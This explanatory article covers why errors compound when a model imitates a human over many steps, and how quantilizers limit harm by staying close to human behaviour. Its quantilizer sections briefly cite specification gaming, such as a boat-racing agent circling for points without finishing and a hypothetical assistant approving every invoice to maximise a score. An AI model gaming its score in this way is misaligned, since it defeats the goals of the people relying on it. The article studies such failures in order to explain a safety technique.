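# Compounding error and state drift when a model imitates people over many steps

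## What is sequential imitation, and why would a quantilizer rest on it?

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a system learns to do a task from records of someone else doing it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to program, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm, or filling in forms on a computer. The imitation is sequential when the task takes many actions in a row and each action changes the situation for the next. A small early error can then put the learner in a situation no demonstrator encountered, where its training offers little guidance, and further errors tend to follow. This is an old problem in robotics, and it also matters for the quantilizer, a proposal from AI safety research. A quantilizer limits the harm an AI agent can do by keeping its choices close to those a person might make, so it needs a model of the person.

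### A clerk and her imitator

Suppose a clerk takes 100 actions to process each invoice from a supplier. She opens the email, saves the attachment, looks up the supplier, finds the purchase order, types the amounts into a form, picks an account code from a menu, and so on until she sends the invoice for approval. Her employer wants a software assistant that does the job as she would.

A *state* is everything that the clerk or the assistant can base the next action on. It includes what the screen shows and any relevant history, such as the clerk's memory of having already phoned this supplier. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The clerk has a policy, though nobody could write it down. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in processing one invoice. The *horizon*, T, is the number of actions in the task, so here T = 100.

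The simplest way to build the assistant is *behavioural cloning*. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) describes the method for robots, which observe a supervisor and then infer a control policy. In the office, the employer records the clerk for some months, cuts the recordings into pairs of a state and the action she took there, and trains a model to predict the action from the state. The employer holds back some recordings to test the model. The *per-step error*, ε, is how often the model's action differs from the clerk's in those recordings.

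Firms do collect data of this kind. In April 2026 Meta began recording its US staff's clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. A spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* said that agents that complete everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers. *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that by late June Meta was looking into security concerns about the tool and was due to pause it for an unknown period.

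### A shift the learner causes itself

Supervised learning normally assumes that the cases a model meets in use resemble its training data. When they no longer do, statisticians call it *covariate shift*. Suppose the firm also has a program that sorts scanned invoices by type, trained on invoices from domestic suppliers. If the firm starts buying abroad, the layouts change and the program makes more mistakes. The problem is contained, because the change came from the new suppliers rather than the program, and sorting one invoice wrongly does not affect the next. The firm can mostly fix it by retraining the program on a batch of foreign invoices.

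But suppose that at step 12 the assistant picks the wrong one of two suppliers with nearly identical names. The next screen shows a supplier record with no matching purchase order. The clerk reads the names, so she hardly ever saw that screen in this task, and the recordings contain almost nothing about what she would do there. The assistant still has to act, and it may do what she usually does on the most similar familiar screen. If that is to create a new purchase order, the run moves even further from her usual path. This movement away from the states that people visit is *state drift*. *Compounding error* is the growth in total error when early errors make later ones more likely or more serious.

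Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard notation. Write π for the learner's policy, π* for the expert's, and d(π) for the distribution of states that a policy meets, averaged over the T steps of the task. If an action's cost lies between 0 and 1, the total cost of running π is

J(π) = T × (expected cost per step, over states drawn from d(π)).

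Behavioural cloning picks the policy with the smallest prediction loss over states drawn from d(π*), the clerk's states. The employer cares about the loss over d(π), the assistant's own states, and nothing in the training procedure ties the second loss to the first. The engineer can't compute d(π) and train on it, because nobody has a full model of how the office software, the suppliers and the colleagues respond. The only way to find out which states a policy reaches is to run it. d(π) also changes whenever π does, and Ross and colleagues point out that this dependence makes the optimisation problem non-convex even when the loss is convex.

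Suppose the per-step error ε is 1 per cent and departures are independent. The assistant then completes all 100 steps without a departure in about 37 per cent of runs (0.99^100). In the other 63 per cent, ε gives the chance of the first departure but does not measure what follows it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

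Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that practitioners often see a dramatic divergence between error on held-out data and performance once the learner acts, particularly when the policy takes its own previous actions as input. This is awkward for the assistant because a clerk's memory of what she has just done is a legitimate part of the state.

### Why people are harder to copy than programs

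A clerk demonstrating a task may respond differently to the same screen on different occasions, and an engineer can't collect the clerk's response to every possible screen. A script would always return the same action for a given screen, and an engineer could run it on any screen, including ones its own actions would never lead to.

The person being imitated varies in how she works, and her colleagues vary more. One fills in the date before the amount, and another does the reverse. Both orders work, but a model that blends them can leave a field empty. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured effects of this sort using demonstrations from people who steered robot arms remotely. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, plain behavioural cloning succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time after 200 demonstrations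 by one experienced operator, but only 52.7 per cent after 300 demonstrations by six operators of mixed skill. Skill also mattered when the amount of data was equal. With 100 demonstrations in each set, the success rate was 58.7 per cent using data from the two best operators and 22.0 per cent using data from the two least experienced.

People also act on what they remember. When Mandlekar and colleagues gave the cloned policy a memory of past observations, success on a long task in which one arm hands a hammer to the other rose from 17.3 to 71.3 per cent. On their hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, memory raised success from 20.0 to 67.3 per cent when the policy worked from camera images, but lowered it from 29.3 to 19.3 per cent when the policy received exact object positions. Memory can therefore greatly improve a policy or make it worse, which fits the warning from Spencer and colleagues.

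The clerk also gets tired and makes mistakes at five o'clock that don't happen at nine, but nothing on the screen records the fatigue. A model without that information learns a mixture of the clerk's fresh and tired behavior, so it may make those mistakes at any hour.

When a clerk mistypes an amount and fixes it, a model cloned from her learns to mistype at roughly her rate, but it also learns how to recover. Those corrections are probably the most valuable part of the recordings. Meta's recordings include how staff fix mistakes as well as how they complete multi-step workflows, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta reportedly begins tracking employee mouse and keyboard activity to train AI* (2026). But a person corrects only the mistakes she makes, so the better she is at avoiding a situation, the less the data contain about it. A competent clerk never pays the same invoice four times, for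 example, so no recording shows how she would fix that.

The list makes the added difficulty of imitating people look more certain than it is. Mandlekar and colleagues included machine-generated demonstrations for two easy tasks, and on those tasks plain cloning did better with the human data (100 against 65.3 per cent for lifting a cube). Their machine data came from a reinforcement learner saved at many stages of its training, both good and bad, so the result doesn't compare people with a consistent programmed expert. It does suggest that consistency and skill matter more than whether the demonstrator is human.

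### The quantilizer

So far the aim has been for the assistant to do as well as the clerk. An employer may want it to do better, and the obvious method is to have it choose whatever scores highest on some measure, such as invoices cleared per hour. But scores leave things out, and an assistant that maximised this one might approve every invoice. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, recalls a learner trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which maximised its points by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race.

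Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. A quantilizer is an agent that starts from a *base distribution*, a list of possible actions weighted by how likely a person is to take each. It ranks the actions by score, then chooses at random, in proportion to those weights, from the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer confined to actions that a person might take.

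In a made-up decision from the invoice task, the invoice amount does not match the purchase order. The table lists the options from the highest score (fastest) to the lowest, with the clerk's own habits as the base and q = 0.1.

| Action | Clerk | Quantilizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the invoice as it stands | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Change the amount to match the order | 12% | 80% | 6.7 |
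| Ask a colleague | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| Return the invoice to the supplier | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The top tenth of the distribution contains all 2 percentage points for approving and 8 of the 12 for changing the amount. Dividing each by 0.1 gives probabilities of 20 per cent for approving and 80 per cent for changing the amount.

The safety property follows in two steps. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. An action wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q. The action on the boundary contributes only part of its weight, so for it Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Every other action has Q(a) = 0. Hence, for every action,

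Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The ratio Q(a)/D(a), the *likelihood ratio*, never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D.

With q = 0.1 the expected cost rises at most tenfold, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundredfold. In the example, suppose approving a mismatched invoice costs the firm $1,000 on average and the other actions cost nothing. The clerk's decisions then cost an average of $20 each, and those of the quantilizer with q = 0.1 cost $200, which is the tenfold limit. A pure maximizer approves every time, so its decisions cost $1,000 each.

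This bound is useful because nobody has to know c. The inequality holds for every non-negative cost, including those the designer never thought of. If another agent makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, a cost that falls only on that action breaks the bound. Among agents that respect this cap, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the best actions.

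However, the bound is a multiple of the clerk's own rate of ruinous decisions, so it gives little protection when that rate is high. If she does something ruinous once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 100,000, but if she does it once in ten, the bound allows the quantilizer to do it every time. Carey's version of the guarantee includes this dependence. If the score never understates the true value of an action, and the hidden loss in the human demonstrations averages at most k, then the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q.

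The condition about understating matters more than it may seem. Suppose that returning odd invoices sometimes uncovers a large fraud, which the score doesn't count as a benefit, and that some of the clerk's quicker habits do hidden damage of about the same size. Her hidden effects cancel on average, so she looks harmless. But a quantilizer that favours speed keeps the damage and drops the benefit. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. MIRI's summary lists a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

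### Why a human base, and what stands in for it

The bound holds for any base distribution, but a useful quantilizer needs a base that contains useful actions and has a low expected cost. A uniform choice over all possible keystrokes would be a useless base, since most random keystroke sequences achieve nothing and some do harm. Ordinary human conduct is the best-known candidate. A clerk, for example, gets invoices paid and very rarely ruins the company. Strategies that a person would find bizarre have tiny probabilities under such a base, and a quantilizer can raise those probabilities only by a limited factor.

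A quantilizer can improve on the clerk only because her actions in a given state vary, though that variation also makes her hard to clone. If she always did the same thing in that state, the top tenth of her distribution would be that same thing, and quantilizing would change nothing.

But nobody can write down the clerk's distribution. The natural workaround, which Jermyn (2022) takes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is to train a generative model on human actions and sample from it. A simple quantilizer then draws n actions from the model and keeps the one with the best score. The cap on how much more likely an action can become still holds, with n in place of 1/q, because an action can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Jermyn is sceptical that this gains much. As q shrinks, the agent relies more on improbable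 outputs, where the model may no longer resemble any person its makers would trust. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than the alternatives, not to make generative models safer, and that the bigger worry is a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with. That worry seems right, and it applies more strongly to the model than to the clerk.

Carey made this substitution in experiments on three simulated tasks. He ranked recorded human runs by a flawed score and trained quantilizers by behavioural cloning on the best of them. He had only samples from the base distribution, and he names this and the cloned model's error as reasons the guarantee might fail in practice. The quantilizers beat agents that maximised the flawed score on all three tasks, but they clearly beat a plain imitator on only one. On video pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee,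 they did somewhat worse than the imitator. This may be partly because keeping only the best runs shrinks the training set, as the top eighth of 380 pinball games is about 48 games. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the LessWrong forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

When a quantilizer samples from an imitator, the inequality compares it with the imitator rather than with the clerk. If the imitator gives 0.1 per cent probability to an action the clerk would never take, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take that action 1 per cent of the time, and the bound still holds. Such errors are most likely in unfamiliar states, which is also where a drifting assistant ends up. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator whose probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty must, in novel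 situations, give meaningful probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out.

This raises two questions. The first is how far an imitator drifts over a long task, and what makes the drift better or worse. The second is whether a bound for one decision still holds for many, which would remain a question even if the imitator were perfect. The derivation above covers a single decision, but the invoice takes a hundred, and according to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

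## Why can the cost of small errors grow with the square of the task's length?

Suppose that at each action the assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping, meaning that it departs from what the clerk would do. If each slip wastes only one action, the expected number of wasted actions is 0.1 on a task of 100 actions and 1 on a task of 1,000. If a slip also wastes every later action, the expected number rises to about 4.9 on the shorter task and 368 on the longer one.

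Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can get. Their theorem, as Ross and colleagues restate it, covers any task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If the imitator's per-step error is ε in the states the human visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the imitator's expected total cost and J(π*) is the human's. Like the quantilizer's bound, this holds whatever the costs are. The human doesn't have to be good at the task either, because the theorem limits only what the imitator adds to the human's own cost.

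### The proof

We have the clerk process an invoice while the assistant runs in the background. At each step the assistant outputs the action it would take, and the office software ignores it. We write ε₁ for the chance that the assistant's output differs from the clerk's action at step 1, ε₂ for step 2, and so on. The per-step error ε is the average of these chances, so they add up to Tε. We assume for now that the clerk always does the same thing in the same state.

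Until the first disagreement, the assistant acting alone would have produced exactly the clerk's run. It can leave her path by step t only if it disagrees with her at one of the steps up to t. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

chance of having left her path by step t ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t.

Runs that are still on her path at step t cost the same as hers at that step. Runs that have left it cost at most 1 more. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore also at most ε₁ + … + ε_t. Now add this up over all T steps. The first error term appears in all T of the sums, the second in T − 1 of them, and the last in only one:

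total extra cost ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the model can make a mistake, and the other comes from the number of steps that a mistake can affect. When the error is the same at every step, the middle expression equals εT(T + 1)/2, roughly half the bound. The expression reaches the full T²ε only when the errors come early, because early mistakes can affect the most steps.

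*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) gives a shorter version of the argument. At most a fraction Tε of runs contain any disagreement, and no run can lose more than T, so the loss is at most T²ε.

No run can cost more than T in total, so the theorem gives no information once ε reaches 1/T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant. To guarantee an expected extra cost of no more than 1, an engineer needs an error rate of at most one in 10,000 for a task of 100 actions and at most one in a million for a task of 1,000.

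### States with no weight in the training loss

The proof assumes the worst about what happens after a departure, namely that every later step costs the maximum. It has to, because ε contains no information about those steps. Written out, the loss that behavioural cloning minimises is

ε = Σ d(π*)(s) × (chance that the imitator errs in state s),

where the sum runs over all states and d(π*)(s) is the share of her steps that the clerk spends in state s. A state she never reaches has a share of zero. An engineer could replace the imitator's action probabilities there with any others, and the loss would stay exactly the same. A state she reaches very rarely is almost as free. If she spends one action in 100,000 on some screen, the worst possible behaviour on that screen adds only 0.00001 to ε.

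Testing on held-back recordings doesn't reveal this problem, because they also contain only states the clerk reached. Training on more recordings lowers ε, which makes departures from those states rarer, but the recordings still include no examples of screens she never sees.

The model's behavior on an unfamiliar screen depends on its design, the random seed used in training, and which familiar screens look similar. If the clerk uses a "back" button on a dozen other screens, the model may well press it correctly on a new one. The theorem implies only that a low training loss doesn't guarantee this.

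### A worst case with three screens

The cost can reach the full T²ε even in a very simple task. Suppose the clerk's first action is to open either the live ledger or an old copy of it. She always opens the live one, where each of her actions has a cost of 0. Opening the copy has a cost of 1, as does every action inside it. The copy has a button that switches to the live ledger, but the clerk has never had to use it.

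Suppose two imitators each perform a task of T = 100 steps. At the opening screen, each opens the old copy with probability 0.1. In the live ledger, both behave exactly like the clerk. The opening screen is one of the clerk's 100 steps, so both imitators have a per-step error of 0.1/100 = 0.001 on her steps. They differ only inside the old copy, where imitator A immediately presses the switch button and imitator B keeps entering the invoice.

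| | Per-step error in the clerk's states | Cost if it opens the copy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator A | 0.001 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Imitator B | 0.001 | 100 | 10 |

Imitator B's expected cost of 10 is exactly T²ε. No test on the clerk's recordings could distinguish the two imitators, even though B's expected cost is fifty times as high. The task itself allows easy recovery. If the clerk took over after the wrong ledger opened, she would fix the problem with one click, and the quadratic cost arises because B never learned to do the same.

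Ross and Bagnell's own example has the same total. Ross and colleagues report its cost as (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which leaves T²ε in the ledger task, where the clerk's own cost is zero. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that an example of this kind needs only three states. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, use a harsher three-state task in which the first action leads permanently to one of two states. That task has no switch button, so even a human who took over after the slip could not undo it.

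A reasonable objection to examples like the ledger is that they show how much a policy with error ε could cost, but not that training would ever produce such a policy. The clerk passes through the opening screen every time, so one recording is enough to show which ledger to open. Rajaraman and colleagues make this point about Ross and Bagnell's example, where behavioural cloning reaches zero extra cost after a single demonstration.

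Rajaraman and colleagues show that growth with the square of the task's length can be unavoidable. In the tasks they construct, some states turn up so seldom that a limited set of recordings misses them. The learner has to guess what to do there, and a wrong guess spoils what follows. For any learner, there is a task on which its expected extra cost is at least about S × T²/N, where S is the number of possible states, T is the number of steps and N is the number of recordings. Behavioural cloning achieves this rate when the human always acts the same way in a given state, so no other method can guarantee slower growth with T in this general setting. Under other assumptions, Foster and colleagues obtain linear growth in some cases, while *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the growth can be exponential.

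### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People often illustrate compounding error with the chance that a run of T steps contains any error, which is 1 − (1 − ε)^T if each step independently has probability ε of an error. This chance can't exceed 1 and never grows faster than Tε, so it can't be the source of a quadratic cost.

The expected number of errors is Tε if the error rate stays at ε. The expected cost is also Tε if each error has a cost of 1 and the run returns to the human's path immediately.

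The square comes from the cost of an error's consequences. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate this cost for the case where the first error spoils every later step. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and adds a cost of T − t + 1, counting step t itself. Multiplying the probability by the cost and summing over all steps gives the last column below, for ε = 0.001.

| T | Chance of any error | Cost if each error is repaired at once | Cost if no error is repaired |
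|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 9,001 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the unrepaired cost by 89, close to the hundredfold rise that a square implies. The factor is 75 from 100 to 1,000 steps, and only 24 from 1,000 to 10,000. By 10,000 steps nearly every run has gone wrong, typically around the thousandth step, so lengthening the task just adds more spoiled steps. The growth is quadratic only while Tε is well below 1, which is also the range in which people would want to use the assistant.

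Whether the damage can grow with the square of the task's length depends on how the employer counts it. Foster and colleagues write the bound as R × T × ε up to a constant, where R is the most that a whole run can lose and T is the number of steps. If an invoice is either right or wrong, R is 1 for a task of any length, and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the damage can increase at every step, as when an assistant keeps posting payments to the wrong account, R is T and the bound grows with T². The percentages in the table are the right figures for the first way of counting, and the last column is closer to what matters for the second.

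The number of errors can also grow quadratically with the task's length. Tε is the number of errors for an imitator that stays in the human's states. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains that one would hope for Tε mistakes, but an imitator can make on the order of T²ε because one early mistake may lead to a long sequence of them.

Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time has only its own previous output. They give a formula for the expected number of mistakes, and the same formula applies to a sequence that should alternate between 0 and 1. If a model has learned to output the opposite of the last digit, with an error rate of ε, then after one slip it keeps alternating, but every digit is wrong until a second slip puts it back in phase. With ε = 0.001,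 the formula gives 4.7 wrong digits in a sequence of 100 and 284 in a sequence of 1,000. Almost all of those digits are still the opposite of the digit before, so they are errors when compared with the intended sequence but not when compared with the rule.

### A clerk who varies

The proof assumed that the clerk always does the same thing in the same state. A quantilizer needs a clerk whose choices in a given state vary, and the simple definition of per-step error doesn't work for her. In the mismatched invoice example, the clerk's four options had probabilities of 2, 12, 36 and 50 per cent. A perfect copy of her policy, drawing at random with the same probabilities, would match her actual choice only 39 per cent of the time, so its measured error would be 61 per cent.

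A better measure compares the probabilities themselves. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a policy that never does anything the clerk might do. Rajaraman and colleagues confirm that the T²ε bound still holds, up to a constant, when ε is this distance. The proof still works because random draws from two distributions can be paired so that they differ with probability equal to the distance. However, the distance is hard to estimate because each recorded visit to a screen shows only one choice. Estimating the clerk's probabilities accurately takes many visits, and more when she has more actions to choose from.

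Syed and Schapire keep the simple measure and consider an imitator that always makes the same choice in a given state and step. Suppose it matches the clerk's recorded action on all but a fraction ε of occasions at each step. Call a state settled if she takes the imitator's action there with probability at least 1 − √ε. In every other state the mismatch rate is above √ε, so those states can take up at most a fraction √ε of her time, or the total would exceed ε. The settled states add at most √ε × T² to the cost and the others add at most the same again, which gives

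extra cost ≤ 2√ε × T².

This bound is much weaker than T²ε. For T = 100, it is useful only if ε is below 0.000025, whereas the original theorem's bound is useful whenever ε is below 0.01.

Their second theorem covers a human who is already close to the best possible. The bound is then 4εT³ plus the amount by which the human falls short of the best. It grows with the cube of the task's length, but halving ε halves the first term, whereas the earlier bound would need ε to fall to a quarter. The dependence on ε improves because a human who can't be improved on varies only between equally good actions. If such a clerk sometimes enters the date first and sometimes the amount, an imitator that always picks one order loses nothing. This is fine for an employer who only wants the invoices done, but it would leave a quantilizer with no alternatives to choose from.

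### Tasks without a fixed end

Working through an inbox all year is a task with no natural length T. Theorists usually handle this by discounting, which multiplies a cost t steps in the future by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of T. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and a γ of 0.999 to 1,000.

The discounted proof also shows the two factors separately. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, first bound the state drift. If ε is the average total variation distance between the two policies in the human's states, then the distance between the states the imitator visits and those the human visits is at most ε × γ/(1 − γ). Adding the difference in what the two do once they are in a state raises this to ε/(1 − γ). Turning a difference in behaviour into a difference in total cost then multiplies it by 1/(1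 − γ) again. For costs between 0 and 1, this gives

extra cost ≤ ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the drift is at most 0.099 and the extra cost is at most 10, which equals T²ε for a 100-step task.

In their 2020 paper, the same three researchers gave several methods only three demonstrations each of simulated walking and running tasks. As the effective horizon grew, behavioural cloning fell behind a method that is trained to match the states the human visited as well as the human's actions. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive again, which fits the formula because a large multiplier does little harm when ε is close to zero.

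Bagnell suggests reading T in the fixed-length theorem as the length of time over which a mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the whole job. Suppose the assistant handles 50 invoices a day at 100 actions each, with ε = 0.001, and cannot repair its own errors. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the day, the assistant loses about 4,008 of its 5,000 actions on average. If the software returns to a clean home screen after every invoice, the assistant loses about 244.

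## When is the growth slower or faster than quadratic?

The T²ε bound assumes almost nothing about the task, the clerk or the training method, so it has to allow for the worst combination of the three. Under narrower assumptions, the growth can be proportional to T or T^1.5. With continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, it can be exponential in T. Some results below start from ε, the error rate after training, and others from N, the number of recordings. The difference matters because ε can itself depend on T.

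### Screens missing from the recordings

Rajaraman and colleagues proved a lower bound of about S × T²/N for tasks with S states. It applies to a model that has a separate rule for each step and each screen, and so learns nothing about one screen from seeing another. The errors come from moderately rare screens. If a screen turns up in one run out of 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 recordings will not include it (0.999^1,000). Much more common screens are almost certainly in the recordings, and the assistant will hardly ever meet much rarer ones. In the worst case, the moderately rare screens together create a chance of about S/N that the assistant has to guess at any given step, so S/N replaces ε in T²ε.

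Rajaraman and colleagues show that the worst case stays at S × T²/N even if the assistant makes N practice runs during training and a clerk tells it, at each screen, what she would have done. The practice runs miss rare screens just as the recordings did, and the clerk can't advise on a screen that never came up. Her advice on how to recover doesn't help either, because errors in these tasks are permanent.

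Questions do help when errors are recoverable. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the clerk takes over straight afterwards. In the ledger task μ is 2, one for opening the old copy and one for leaving it. Spencer and colleagues restate a theorem by Ross and colleagues that limits the extra cost to μTε, provided ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. DAgger tries to make that error rate small by asking the expert about those states. With μ = 2, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.2 wasted actions, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound.

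### What a simulator adds

A learner can also do better if it knows how the task responds to every action, as it would with an exact simulator of the office software. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) analyses an algorithm called Mimic-MD, which copies the clerk on screens that appear in the recordings. On other screens, it uses its knowledge of the task to choose actions that keep the states it visits close to hers. Similarly, recordings of a driver may not show how to get back onto the road after leaving it, but a learner that knows how the car moves can work it out.

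The gap between Mimic-MD's performance and the demonstrator's grows at most as S × T^1.5/N. For a task of 100 steps, the factor that depends on T is 1,000, compared with 10,000 under quadratic growth. The same paper proves that with three or more states no method can guarantee better than about T^1.5/N, so a perfect simulator doesn't by itself make the growth linear. The 2020 paper also gives Mimic-MD a second guarantee, T × √(S/N), which is linear in T. But this bound falls more slowly as recordings accumulate, and it is the smaller of the two only while N is below S × T.

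Knowing that the clerk does her job as well as possible helps further, but only with the simulator. For three-state tasks where only the final outcome counts, the 2021 paper gives a method whose extra error is about 1/N regardless of the task's length. Without a simulator, the worst case is still S × T²/N even with this knowledge.

### Whether the model can represent the clerk

A demonstrator is *realizable* if the model can represent her policy. Spencer and colleagues use this condition to divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited recordings.

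In the easy regime the clerk is realizable. Enough recordings then drive ε to zero, and T²ε goes to zero with it.

In the other two regimes she is not, so some error remains however much data the employer collects. What matters then is whether she visits the states that the assistant will reach. Let C be the largest factor by which the assistant visits any state more often than she does. If the assistant reaches a state she never visits, C is infinite. Spencer and colleagues call this the hard regime, where a cost of order T²ε is unavoidable unless the learner can consult her. If C is finite, in what they call the Goldilocks regime, the extra cost of behavioural cloning is at most

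the smaller of T × C × μ × ε and T²ε.

With C = 5 and the other values unchanged, the limit is 1 wasted action instead of 10. Spencer and colleagues also show that a simulator can remove the factor C without asking the demonstrator anything more. They speculate that many real problems fall in this regime.

C is hard to know in advance because it depends on the imitator as well as the clerk. Suppose the clerk opens the old ledger by accident once in 100 invoices and switches back at once, so she spends an average of 0.01 steps per invoice there. An imitator that opens it once in ten invoices and also switches back at once spends an average of 0.1 steps there, so C is 10. An imitator that opens it once in ten invoices but stays until the end spends an average of 9.9 steps there, so C is 990 and the quadratic limit is the smaller of the two limits. C is finite because the clerk sometimes opens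 the old ledger too, but it stays small only if the imitator learns from her mistakes how to switch back.

### Fitting whole runs

The most important correction to the quadratic bound concerns the loss that training minimises. Suppose the employer tests an assistant on 1,000 held-back invoices of 100 actions each and finds 100 wrong actions. The per-step error ε is 0.001, so the T²ε bound is 10. The 100 errors might all be in one invoice or spread across 100 invoices. If a run can lose at most 100, the expected loss is at most 100 times the share of runs that contain an error, which gives a limit of 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The per-step error is the same in both cases, so a bound based on it alone has to allow for the worse one.

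*Log loss* measures how well the model fits whole runs. The loss at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the clerk took. Over a run, these losses add up to minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and that product is the chance that the model would have made all her choices. Minimising the total therefore picks the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable. Log loss is also the usual loss for training language models.

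Foster and colleagues turn this into a bound for a realizable clerk who always does the same thing in the same state. Write K for the natural logarithm of the number of policies that the model can represent, and R, as before, for the most that a whole run can lose. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings,

extra cost ≤ 8R × (K + ln(2/δ))/N.

The length of the task affects the limit only through R and, in some cases, K. For a model with about 12 million candidate policies, K is 16.3. With 10,000 recordings and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 1.6 wasted actions on a task of 100 actions and 16 on a task of 1,000. Real neural networks can represent infinitely many policies, so the theory replaces K with other measures of their complexity.

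The proof has to relate the clerk's states to the assistant's, the step where the older argument picked up a factor of T. As in the T²ε proof, the clerk does a run while the assistant only proposes actions, and there is some chance that they disagree at least once. If the assistant does the run while the clerk proposes, that chance is the same, because both arrangements give the same probability to each run on which they agree throughout. So if the chance of disagreement is small on the clerk's runs, it is also small on the assistant's.

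Whether K grows with T depends on whether the model shares parameters across steps, as a single network that handles every step does. If K stays fixed in such a model, the extra cost grows as T × K/N when each step can cost up to 1, and it doesn't grow with T at all when R is fixed. A model with a separate rule for every step has a K proportional to T, which multiplies each rate by another T. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their quadratic lower bound for models of that kind, so it doesn't conflict with the slower rates. K can still grow when parameters are shared, because a longer task may need a more complicated policy, as Foster and colleagues note for the task of closing a sequence of nested brackets in the right order.

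### How much can questions still gain?

Log loss already removes the extra factor of T, so an interactive learner can do little more to slow the growth of error with T. Foster and colleagues prove that for any method, whether or not it can question the expert, there is a task on which it does worse than the expert by at least about T/N. The task has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and each error adds at most 1 to that gap if the expert then takes over.

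A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 uses a special form on which every action differs from the usual one. With 1,000 recordings, the assistant has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen the form, in which case it may get all 100 actions wrong. Questions don't help much because the assistant also meets this supplier in only one in 1,000 of its own practice runs.

The result is that no interactive method is better for every set of policies, though one can be far better for some. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the task has two steps. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second step offers an easy way to correct any first action. A learner with only recordings has to reproduce the pattern, and it needs more recordings the more complicated the pattern is. A learner that can query the expert skips the pattern and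 learns the correction in a handful of runs. In another example, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which of two policies she follows, and only a learner that goes there on purpose benefits. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived. The two-step example does resemble office work, where learning to fix a badly chosen template may be easier than learning why the clerk chose hers.

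### Variation makes learning slower

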